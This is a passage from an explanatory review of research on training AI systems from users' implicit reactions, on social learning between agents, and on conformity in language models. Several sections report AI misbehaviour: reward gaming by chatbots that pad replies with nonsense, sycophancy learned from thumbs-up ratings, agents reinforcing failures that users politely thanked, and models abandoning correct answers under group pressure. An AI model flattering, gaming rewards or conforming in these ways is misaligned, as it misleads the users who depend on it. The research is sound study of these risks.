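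Interpreting the message is harder than detecting it. The user may have found the first answer bad because the assistant should have questioned the assumption about payment. Or the answer may have been useful because it persuaded the user to give up on annual payments. The user may also be satisfied and want a second figure for comparison. Training should make the first answer less likely only if it was bad. *UPSHIFT* (2026) formally states the usual assumption that when a message contains feedback, the user will on average be more satisfied with the next response than with the previous one. This assumption can fail in any one conversation, because a follow-up may move the task forward or the user's goals may change.

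The software must also decide which response the message refers to. Liu and colleagues always assigned it to the most recent one, though they acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer. If our user had asked about marketing before returning to cash, this rule would have penalised the answer about marketing.

To make the reaction usable for training, Peng and colleagues then rate it on a four-level scale: explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). Their reward model estimates the probabilities that the reaction to an answer will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 for the $20,000 answer, its score is 2.15.

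A developer can also have a model use the follow-up to rewrite the first answer, for example by adding a warning about the payment assumption. The developer can then use the rewrite as an example answer, or as the chosen reply in a DPO pair with the original as the rejected one.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a score nor a rewrite. They show the model the original request together with the user's later message, and compute how probable each token of the original answer would then have been. The advantage of a token is

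log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the token "20" has a probability of 0.6 that drops to 0.2 once the model sees the follow-up, its advantage is −1.10, and the update makes it less likely. In the paper's illustrations, an unrelated follow-up such as "What is 27*4?" left the probabilities almost unchanged, so the model learned almost nothing. But the question about monthly payments is related to the first answer and calls for a different figure, so the method would probably penalise the $20,000 answer even if the user had only changed their mind.

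### Early experiments with conversation and faces

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on the reactions of people who talked to them. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. From this text they computed rewards for positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words typed by the user, and laughter, measured by counting every "ha". They also rewarded replies that asked questions or were close in meaning to the user's message. To link a reaction to earlier words, they used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward after each choice, giving less weight to later rewards.

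Ninety crowdworkers then talked to the retrained models and rated them on five seven-point scales, including quality and empathy. Three versions trained with a KL penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7 in total, while three without it scored between 10.6 and 11.9. One version without the penalty had learned to ask a question every turn and fill each reply to the maximum length, often with nonsense.

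The researchers also trained models on one reward at a time. The model trained on users' sentiment scored 15.4, compared with 13.0 for the one trained on deliberate upvotes and downvotes, which users seldom gave, but the margins of error overlapped. A model trained on laughter did no better than the one trained on votes. The reward-trained models drew more positive reactions from users than the original pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. They had become more cheerful and supportive, which could please users without improving the conversations.

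In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether an agent could learn from people's facial reactions. They recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions but not that a system would learn from them.

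Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the video. A neural network then estimated which of the three events had occurred, using a time window that extended past the event because people often react late. Even people found this difficult. Six of the researchers watched recordings in which colours disguised the objects, and tried to use the observers' faces to rank the objects by reward. Five did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically clear margin.

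The network ranked the objects better than chance on new recordings of the same observers. The researchers then let the taxi learn from the live reactions of ten new people, one session each. It earned more than a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to optimal behaviour. The network also transferred to a robot sorting rubbish. When its scores for eight robot movements were averaged across observers, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true order, where 0 is chance.

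These observers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch, whereas at home someone may frown at a phone message while a robot is working. A smile can also express frustration as well as pleasure. Cui and colleagues define implicit feedback to include tone of voice and gestures, but they tested only faces and head movements.

### Does training on follow-up messages help?

Written conversations avoid some of these problems because the user is clearly addressing the assistant. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from WildChat and another 20,000 from LMSYS, which was collected on the Chatbot Arena website. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer in each conversation, using either the original request alone or the request and the user's complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models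 on these answers. The table shows how the models scored after training on answers written without and with the complaint. The tests were MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and 500 longer requests from WildBench.

| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, without → with | WildBench, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
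| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results in three of four cases on the short questions but worsened them in all four on the longer ones. On WildBench, Vicuna ended up below 26.0, its score before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow a clear and detailed request less closely.

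Jin and colleagues found a benefit in a similar comparison. They rebuilt WildChat conversations with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had the same model rewrite answers that users had tried to correct. They then trained the model with DPO on conversations from 1,268 users. A judge model estimated how often each user would prefer the new answers to ChatGPT's original ones. This win rate rose from 32.5 per cent before training to 52.0 per cent afterwards. It was 46.3 per cent when the model rewrote answers without the users' messages, so most of the gain did not depend on what users had said. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, the two kinds of rewrite produced win rates of 35.2 and 34.7 per cent.

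Data selection mattered more. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor rewrites and low-quality conversations. Training improved the user-based result by 23.4 points with this filter and by only 2.5 without it. The filter itself comes from earlier preference training, so the method does not learn from users' reactions alone.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that Liu and colleagues' results reflect a fault in the evaluation. They asked models to revise answers with and without feedback and checked whether each revision fixed the problem. On 1,000 responses from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B. When only the revision with feedback had worked, a stronger judge model comparing the two revisions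 chose it in only 34 per cent of Gemini's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen's. Judges also did worse on problems that a similar model could not fix without help, and tended to reward changes of style.

This is a serious objection to comparisons that rely on a judge model, but it does not settle the dispute. The check on real conversations measures whether a revision addressed the user's feedback, and a model that has read the feedback will naturally do that more often. Human annotators agreed well with this check on artificial errors with a known solution, but only weakly on the real data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model, and they only expect the benefit to carry over to training. A judge's bias also does not easily explain Liu and colleagues' split result, because GPT-4 scored both of their tests.

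Other results from 2026 show modest gains from real conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, about 50,000 exchanges, chosen because they were likely to contain feedback. After training, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard mathematics and programming prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 on the hard prompts.

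Peng and colleagues used 186,000 reactions to train a reward model without preference pairs. Their larger model, with 8 billion weights, scored 69.7 per cent on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a reward model. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8. On the more general RewardBench, Peng and colleagues' model scored 86.0, while most of the conventional models scored 89 or more. Reactions can therefore supply useful information about accuracy, but they do not fully replace deliberate comparisons.

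### Learning what one person wants

Much of the feedback in conversations concerns one person's needs. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the first recipe could still suit other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9 per cent as feedback that should apply to all users asking the same question. Training a shared model on the rest would teach it to apply one person's requirements to everyone.

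The same information also helps with personalisation. Jin and colleagues summarised 5,000 users' histories and found that 50 per cent preferred extensive answers and 36 per cent concise ones. A reward model that averages over users will suit one of these groups badly. They therefore wrote a short description of each user's preferences and gave it to the reward model that ranked 64 candidate answers to each request. A model trained on these rankings won 61.0 per cent of comparisons on personalisation, against 52.7 per cent when the reward model was not given the description. The judge also used a summary of the user's history, so the test favours a method trained on such summaries.

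Kleine Buening and colleagues stored a user's preferences in the weights instead. They had a language model simulate a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and updated Qwen3-4B after its exchanges with this user. The trained model beat the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 exchanges and in more than 95 per cent after 200. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. Another model learned three compatible preferences in sequence without losing the earlier ones. Real users are less consistent than a simulated user with fixed preferences, so these figures probably overstate how quickly the method would work in practice.

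### When users are polite about failures

A system that keeps learning from its users can also compound its mistakes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small agents that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that received the simulated user's reaction but not the task's result. In an online shopping test, one version of this judge counted it as approval when the user politely gave up, for example by thanking the agent for trying. Three of the five agents trained with that version collapsed after learning from such failures on the first night.

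Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five agents stayed close to agents trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than agents that judged their own work, apparently because the stricter judge accepted too few attempts. In a second test, customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. Interpreting reactions better cannot solve this problem, because a reaction contains no information that the user lacked.

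### Arguments for and against using these reactions

Supporters point out that reactions are plentiful, require no extra effort from the user and arise during real tasks. WildChat alone contains more than a million conversations. Jin and colleagues found that its requests were more varied than those in two standard preference datasets. They also found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. Peng and colleagues saw the same advantage when they increased the number of users tenfold.

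People express approval and disapproval unevenly. Suppose 90 of 100 users like blunt corrections and say nothing, while the other 10 complain. Training on these conversations would make the assistant less blunt, although most users liked it as it was. A larger and more varied group of users reduces the influence of any one person but does not correct for satisfied users who say nothing. Facial expressions raise a similar problem because a network trained on some groups may misread others. Cui and colleagues suggest training the network for particular people, which requires data from each of them.

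Users can also steer a system on purpose. Liu and colleagues noticed that people often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels in which users had complained about a justified refusal. In test cases with sensitive requests, the correction raised the share in which their smaller reward model preferred the refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. But on harmless requests, it lowered the share in which the reward model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent.

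Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish honest from hostile feedback. They suggest giving the model written principles for interpreting the user's message, but have not tested this. A system rewarded for pleasant reactions may also learn to provoke them, much as assistants trained on thumbs-up ratings can learn to flatter.

Consent is harder to obtain for a reaction than for a rating. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations, and Cui and colleagues' observers agreed to be recorded. A company could instead record people's faces as they watch advertisements or political messages, infer their opinions and use the results to persuade them. Cui and colleagues name this as a risk of their method. Training on the user's device, as Kongsilp proposes, keeps the conversations private, but users may still not know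 that thanking the assistant will change it.

Telling people that the system adapts to their reactions would meet part of this objection, and Jin and colleagues expect that people would then give more feedback. It would also change the signal, because people could adjust their reactions to control the system.

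## How can an agent form preferences by watching other agents?

Besides learning from users' corrections, an agent can learn from behaviour that was not a response to it, as a new employee does by noticing how colleagues write to clients. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) adopts a broad definition of social learning as learning influenced by observing another individual or what that individual produces. It suggests that text prediction arguably qualifies, since the network learns to reproduce what people have written.

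Seeing another agent choose an option may influence only the observer's next decision, raise the value the observer places on that option, or let the observer infer what the other agent wants.

### Three ways to use another agent's choice

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between options A and B. From experience, it values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, where 1 is the best possible outcome. It chooses by the softmax, which for two options gives

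P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (Q(A) − Q(B))))

Q is the value of an option, and the inverse temperature k controls how consistently the learner picks the option it values more. When k is 5, the learner picks B with probability 0.27. It then sees another agent choose B.

Under decision biasing, the observation moves the probability of choosing B part of the way towards 1:

P(B) ← P(B) + w × (1 − P(B))

With a weight w of 0.3, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.49. The learner's values are still 0.6 and 0.4, so the probability returns to 0.27 once the other agent is gone.

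Value shaping applies the same kind of step to the value:

Q(B) ← Q(B) + a × (1 − Q(B))

If a is 0.2, the value of B rises from 0.40 to 0.52, and the softmax turns this into a probability of 0.40. The immediate effect is smaller than under decision biasing, but it remains when the learner next chooses alone. A second observation raises the value to 0.62 and the probability to 0.52, so the learner now favours B without having tried it again. Basic decision biasing leaves the values unchanged, so a second observation produces a probability of 0.49 again.

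Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The observer assumes some rule by which the other agent chooses, such as the softmax above, and looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If the other agent picks B in 8 of 10 choices and k is 5, the estimated gap between its values is

Q(B) − Q(A) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 5 = 0.28

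The estimate depends on how consistent the other agent's choices are assumed to be. If the consistency parameter k is 10, the same choices imply a reward gap of only 0.14. The estimate also describes the other agent's preference, so the learner can know that its neighbour prefers B and still prefer A. To form a preference of its own, the learner has to adopt the inferred reward or give it some weight when choosing.

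Decision biasing can also indirectly leave a lasting preference. Suppose the bias leads the learner to try B, and B gives a reward of 1. If ordinary reward learning moves B's value 30 per cent of the way to the reward, the value rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and the learner will pick B with probability 0.48 when choosing alone. If B had given no reward, its value would have fallen.

### Which rule fits human choices?

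In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) compared these mechanisms in two experiments with 24 and 44 people. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, and each choice won or lost a point. The better symbol won 70 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second. Between their own choices, participants saw computer-generated choices that they believed were another participant's, but not whether those choices had won. The computer picked the better symbol either 80 or 20 per cent of the time.

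The researchers fitted the three mechanisms to the data, along with a baseline that ignored the other player. When the other player was skilled, value shaping fitted best. It accounted for an estimated 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment and all of them in the second. It also fitted best when the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment with 302 people, accounting for 53 per cent of them.

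The experiments sometimes gave participants several choices in a row after an observation. If the observation biased only the next decision, its influence should have weakened by the second choice. Simulated learners that used decision biasing showed this drop, which did not match the participants' behaviour. Simulations of value shaping and inverse reinforcement learning both reproduced the lasting influence, with value shaping slightly closer to the data.

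In the version of value shaping that fitted best, an observation also moved the value of the unchosen symbol towards −1, the value of a loss. In the worked example, this would reduce A from 0.60 to 0.28 and raise the probability of B to 0.77. This two-sided rule also behaves more sensibly over time, because a rule that only raises values would eventually bring both options close to 1 if the other agent chose each now and then. Leaving aside the learner's own rewards, if the other agent picks B 80 per cent of the time, the values under the two-sided rule settle around 0.6 for B and −0.6 for A.

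The evidence for the lasting effect is stronger than the evidence for its exact mechanism. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that in a single-step task, nobody can distinguish a higher value from an extra reward or a lasting shift in the choice itself. They also did not ask participants to predict the other player. In earlier experiments where participants did make such predictions, they seemed to build a model of the other person's preferences, so people may use different mechanisms for different tasks.

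*Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) describes an experiment suggesting that observation can change the value of an object as well as an action. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct response, but at first the discs did not improve their performance. The discs did improve it after the children watched peers receive them, without seeing what those peers did to earn them. Copying cannot explain this, because the children never saw the action that earned the discs. The article's explanation is that they inferred that their peers wanted the discs and adopted that preference. The result would be the same if watching had raised the discs' value directly, without any inference about their peers.

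### What an agent needs before it learns from an expert

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration that an artificial agent may learn nothing from an expert it can see. Novice agents shared a small grid with two experts and had to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order that could change between episodes. An agent earned 1 point for the first tile it reached and 1 for each further tile in the correct order, and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. The novices saw only the part of the grid near them and received no reward for copying.

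Novices trained with standard reinforcement learning stopped after the first tile in every run, even with experts beside them. Guessing at random between the two remaining tiles has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so stopping is better. The novices could have inferred the right tile from the experts' behaviour, but the training rule made little use of it. Policy-gradient updates scale with reward, so if a novice watches an expert open a door but earns nothing in that episode, its weights don't change.

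Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the next image from the current image and its own action. The penalty was the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual images. Because the experts appeared in these images, the network had to anticipate their movements to predict well. It could learn from watching them even in episodes without reward.

In most of the five runs with this prediction task, the novices ended up scoring higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely. The same network never solved the problem when trained alone, so the prediction task was not enough without experts to watch. Reconstructing the current image instead of predicting the next one also helped, but less.

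The successful novices beat the experts by waiting while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for any mistakes, then following once the order was clear. This strategy depended on the penalty for wrong tiles. When the researchers reduced the penalty from 1.5 to zero, the average value of a random guess rose from −0.25 to 0.5, and the agents learned to explore for themselves. They behaved much like the experts and did not come to rely on social learning.

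These agents acquired a tendency to follow competent agents rather than a preference for any particular tile, since the correct order varied. Without further training, they followed new experts through a four-tile version of the task and through a maze. The researchers compared them with agents trained by behavioural cloning, which raises the probability of the expert's recorded action in each situation and uses the same logarithmic penalty as text prediction. The cloned agents did worse than the original experts in every new environment, because they had learned what an expert did in the old grid and those actions were of little use elsewhere.

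### What remains when the other agent leaves

Following an expert can prevent an agent from becoming competent on its own. Ndousse and colleagues tracked one novice through training. After about 500,000 episodes, its solo performance began to fall, while its performance beside experts kept rising. It had stopped exploring when there was no expert to follow. The researchers then continued training a copy with experts present in only a quarter of the episodes. The copy could still follow experts, and it did better alone than agents that had never trained with them.

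Hillier and colleagues describe a similar result from Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023), whose agents followed a human demonstrator through a navigation task but failed once the demonstrator left. The solution combined memory, a bias towards paying attention to the expert, varied environments, and training in which the expert sometimes disappeared.

One explanation is that the other agent has become the cue for the behaviour. A pigeon may learn to peck when it sees other pigeons pecking, because pecking at those times often leads to food. It has then learned when to peck without learning to value pecking in general. *Social learning through associative processes* (2019) points out that a response learned this way will not occur when the bird is alone.

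In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when an expert leaves learners that use either decision biasing or value shaping. The learners searched a 10-by-10 grid with walls for rewards of up to 75 points and lost a point for each step that earned nothing. An expert that had trained in the same grid for 120 episodes accompanied them for ten episodes and was absent for the next ten. Decision-biasing learners mixed their own policy with one that always stepped towards the expert. Value-shaping learners added a fixed bonus to the value of each action they saw the expert take in a given square.

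The fixed bonus adds the same amount after each observation, whereas the steps in Najar and colleagues' rule shrink as the value nears 1. In the worked example, a fixed bonus of 0.12 and Najar and colleagues' rule would both raise B from 0.40 to 0.52 after one observation. After five observations, B would reach 1.00 with the fixed bonus and 0.80 with the shrinking steps.

The learners also differed in what they stored. Model-free learners kept only the value of each action in each square. Model-based learners also built a map of where each action led. Between real moves, they used this map to rehearse earlier moves and update their values.

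Both kinds of social learner beat the solitary learners while the expert was present. After it left, the value-shaping learners kept up their performance with or without a map. The decision-biasing learners without a map did worse than even the solitary learners without a map. They had followed the expert along a narrow set of paths and had learned little about the rest of the grid. Those with a map continued to improve and overtook the value-shaping learners, apparently because they could work out new routes once the expert no longer influenced their choices.

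The design may exaggerate the collapse. Keßler and colleagues tuned most of the social learners' settings for the ten episodes with the expert, but the solitary learners' settings for all twenty. A decision-biasing learner tuned for both phases might have relied less on the expert.

The simulations also show how an agent can come to share an expert's view of the world without inferring what the expert knows or wants. By the end, all the social learners except the decision-biasing ones without a map had values that correlated more strongly with the expert's than the solitary learners' values did. The model-based social learners also had more accurate copies of the expert's map, especially near the rewards. Both mechanisms led the learners to the squares the expert used, where they had similar experiences and drew similar conclusions. The study did not include a learner that used inverse reinforcement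 learning, so it does not show whether inference would have worked better.

### Inferring how much a group values helping

Inverse reinforcement learning is most useful when the observer has to act in situations where it has never seen the other agent. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train agents on the behaviour of 190 White and 110 Latino participants in the United States. Participants earned points in a cooking game by putting onions in a pot and delivering soup. The other player, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions. Participants could pass it an onion across a bridge, but this took time they could have used to make their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

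The researchers used a method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with an arbitrary reward function, trains an agent on it, and compares the agent's behaviour with the human recordings. The correction for each state of the game is

change in reward ∝ how often people reached the state − how often the agent reaches it

Suppose people put an onion on the bridge in 20 of 100 recordings, but the agent does so in only 5 of 100 games. The difference between the two rates, 0.15, is positive, so the method raises the reward for that state, retrains the agent and compares again. The reward function was a small neural network whose inputs were 18 numbers describing the game, such as the agent's distance from the stove and whether the other player held an onion.

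The agent trained on Latino participants valued an onion in the other player's hands at 0.27, on a scale where an onion in the agent's own pot was worth 1. The agent trained on White participants valued it at 0.08. The agent trained on Latino participants also found sharing more rewarding in six new kitchen layouts.

The researchers then applied these numbers to a game about money, in which an agent with irregular income and expenses could give one unit at a time to a poorer agent. At each step, the agent received a reward of 1 if it had money, plus 0.27 or 0.08 if the other agent had money, and a penalty of 1 if it ran out. Running out therefore reduced its reward by 2. Looking only one step ahead, keeping the other agent from zero is worthwhile if it raises the donor's own risk of running out by less than half the learned value, or 13.5 percentage points for the agent trained on Latino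 participants and 4 points for the other. In the simulations, the agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

The transfer depended on the researchers deciding that an onion in one game corresponded to money in the other. They also did not ask people from the two groups to play the money game, so nobody knows whether the agents' donations match what those people would donate.

The learned numbers are also unlikely to represent the values of two cultures. The difference of 0.10 onions per soup was less than half the typical variation between individuals in the same group, and it was statistically clear only in the first round. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino ones, and gender also appeared to influence sharing. Recent experience mattered too, as participants who had received help from the program in the second round shared about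 twice as much in the third as in the first. The method recovers a reward that fits a group's average behaviour in one game, and an agent that applied this reward to an individual member would often be wrong.

### Preferring familiar company

Agents can also form a preference for the agents they have watched, without copying their choices or inferring their goals. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) raised four orange artificial fish in one virtual tank and four blue ones in another. Each fish saw its tank through a simulated camera and learned to swim by reinforcement learning. Its only reward was for curiosity, measured as a network's error in predicting what the fish would see after its next movement.

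After a million steps of training, the researchers stopped all learning and placed each simulated fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9 per cent of the time near the familiar colour, where 50 per cent would be chance. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, the fish separated by colour. Real zebrafish raised with companions of one pigment type show a similar preference, which the researchers had set out to reproduce.

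McGraw and colleagues explain why a reward for surprise produced a preference for the familiar. The other fish were the least predictable things in an otherwise empty tank, so approaching them earned the most reward. The fish kept this habit because their learning had stopped. If it had continued, they would probably have moved on to whatever surprised them next. The researchers compare the cut-off to the short period after hatching in which some young animals form lasting attachments. They did not train fish without curiosity or leave learning switched on, so the experiment shows that curiosity and a learning cut-off are sufficient for the preference, but not that they are necessary.

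The fish also differed in how strong their preference was, although they had the same learning rule and network design. Five spent more than 90 per cent of the time with the familiar group, while the other three spent only 55 to 63 per cent. All eight had started with different random weights and had different encounters during training. Shared exposure can therefore give every agent the same preference, but at very different strengths.

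### When copying misleads

The value of a copied preference depends on the skill of the agent it comes from. In Najar and colleagues' second experiment, participants chose correctly about 5 percentage points more often when they saw a skilled player than when they had no social information, and about 4 points less often when they saw an unskilled one. Participants seem to have filtered out most of the unskilled players' influence, since the baseline that ignored the other player described their choices best. Imperfect experts also limited Ndousse and colleagues' agents. Only one run in five produced a novice that surpassed such experts, although the novices still did better than agents trained alone.

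To filter out poor models, a learner has to judge their skill, which is difficult when it cannot see their results. Najar and colleagues found that they could explain participants' choices better by adding a measure of trust, which replaces the fixed step size in value shaping:

trust ← trust + m × (agreement − trust)

Agreement is 1 if the other player picks the symbol the learner already values more, and 0 otherwise, while m sets how fast trust changes. The learner doesn't need to know the other player's results, but this rule favours players who share its initial bias. In the worked example, the learner values A more and sees another agent choose B. If trust starts at zero, as it did in the researchers' model, it stays at zero and the observation has no effect, even if B is the better option. The learner would have to discover B's advantage for itself before it began to trust the other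 agent. Najar and colleagues note that a starting trust of zero may be unrealistic where imitation is the main source of information.

An expert's choices can also become outdated. Keßler and colleagues tested this by swapping the values of two rewards just after the expert left. Performance fell for almost all learners, and value-shaping learners were especially vulnerable because they had raised the values of actions that now led to the wrong place. All the learners with a map recovered. Moving the starting positions without changing the rewards caused only a brief dip in performance for most of the social learners, because the expert's routes still led to the best reward.

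Different goals pose a harder problem, because even a skilled agent's current choices may be wrong for the observer. Suppose an assistant works alongside a sales agent that praises every business plan because its company earns a fee from each new client. Under decision biasing or value shaping, the assistant would become more likely to praise a plan after the sales agent did, whatever the sales agent's reason. The experiments with these two mechanisms do not show how much harm this causes, because the learner and the agent it watched always had the same goal. Najar and colleagues told participants that each symbol had the same value for both players, and the simulated experts earned points in the same way as the novices.

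An observer using inverse reinforcement learning could in principle attribute the sales agent's praise to the fee and decline to adopt the goal of earning it. But the observer would have to consider the fee as a possible explanation, or it might conclude that the sales agent thought well of the plan. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people who act against their own preferences also applies, so observing the sales agent for longer would not settle whether it wanted to praise flawed plans or failed to notice the flaws.

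Even a correct inference may yield a reward that the developers do not want. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent trained on a community's behaviour could learn the community's prejudices along with its generosity. They propose filtering what the agent observes and checking what it does, so someone outside the learning process still has to decide which of the community's preferences the agent should adopt.

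## Do language models take on preferences from other models?

A language model can encounter another model's output in its context or in its training data. Suppose a user asks an assistant for its opinion of the flawed business plan, and the context already contains replies from five other assistants praising it. Those replies may sway the assistant's answer. A developer could instead collect the replies and fine-tune the assistant on them. Influence through the context resembles decision biasing, while influence through training is closer to value shaping because it changes the model itself.

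### Following a group's answers

Many tests of influence through the context adapt an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1956. People judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several actors answer, and on most trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) replaced the actors with six simulated agents and the lines with 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of them reasoning problems. Each of 11 models answered the questions alone and then again after the six agents had answered. The conformity rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly alone but wrongly after seeing the group's wrong answer.

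This rate was 24.4 per cent for GPT-4o, 10.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-405B and 39.7 per cent for Gemma-2-27B. In the Qwen2 family, it was 95.3 per cent for the model with 7 billion weights and 28.9 per cent for the one with 72 billion. When the group was right, the smaller Qwen2 model also corrected 98.7 per cent of its mistakes, so it nearly always followed the group, right or wrong. The larger one corrected 56.1 per cent of its mistakes, so it followed the group more often when the group was right. It may have checked the group's answer against its own reasoning. It may also have been less certain of its wrong answers, and so more likely to change them.

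The group's earlier accuracy also affected the models' answers. In one version, the six agents answered the earlier questions correctly and the last one incorrectly. Llama-3-70B gave up a correct answer 33.9 per cent of the time after one round of correct answers from the group and 44.4 per cent after five. In the reverse version, the agents were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. The largest models from five families then abandoned an average of 47.2 per cent of their correct answers, even though the group now agreed with them. Here the models moved away from the group's answer, which Weng and colleagues interpret as learned doubt.

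A conformity rate of this kind can include ordinary inconsistency. A model that samples its answers and gets a question right 80 per cent of the time will get it wrong on a fifth of second attempts, even without a group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking each question 100 times alone and 100 times with each size of group. They tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

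The models filled a blank in a sentence, such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest". Several words fit, so the choice shows a response preference. The researchers first let each model write its own word, then offered it four options. In the group condition, the prompt also listed the answers of up to ten invented participants. All of these participants had chosen the less popular of two words the researchers were comparing.

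With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written both words itself. A single participant raised the share by 22 points, and ten participants had little more effect than five. When the model had never written the group's word, the share rose by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 if it was a partial match and zero if it was distant. For words the models had written themselves, the average rise with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

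These figures do not establish that models resist unlikely suggestions more strongly, because the same influence can look like strong conformity or none, depending on the word's starting probability. Suppose the list of participants multiplies the odds of the group's word by nine. A word with a starting probability of 0.30 rises to 0.79, but one that starts at 0.001 rises to only 0.009, which 100 trials would probably not detect. Similarly, a user's suggestion overturns an answer only if the model favored that answer by a small margin.

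Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could exploit this pattern by moving a model away from its initial answer in small, plausible steps. They did not test such a sequence, since every trial was a new conversation with one message.

### How a population settles on a convention

In these tests the group's answers were fixed in advance. When all the agents are models that react to one another, their influence can accumulate. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same name. Whole populations settled on a shared convention without a central coordinator. They also developed collective biases towards particular names, even when agents tested individually showed none.

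A simplified example shows how copying can turn a slight lead into a convention. Suppose every agent in a large population picks A or B and then copies the majority of three choices it has seen. If a share p of the population picks A, the share in the next round is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

An even split between options A and B stays even, but if chance gives A 55 per cent, its share rises to 98 per cent over the next seven rounds. With perfectly symmetrical agents, A and B would each win in half of all such populations. A collective bias means that the same option wins in more than half of them, and a small asymmetry in how agents react to earlier choices could be enough to cause it. Testing one copy of a model may therefore miss a preference that appears when many copies interact.

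### Do votes change what agents post?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers look for such effects outside the laboratory. Agents driven by language models post, comment and vote there. Two studies of the site's first weeks seem to conflict on whether the votes affect the agents.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analysed about 290,000 posts published up to 8 February. They used software that represents the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, so that they could calculate how far apart two posts are. For each agent, they took ten consecutive posts and picked out the 30 per cent with the highest scores and the 30 per cent with the lowest. They then checked whether the next ten posts had moved towards the successful ones:

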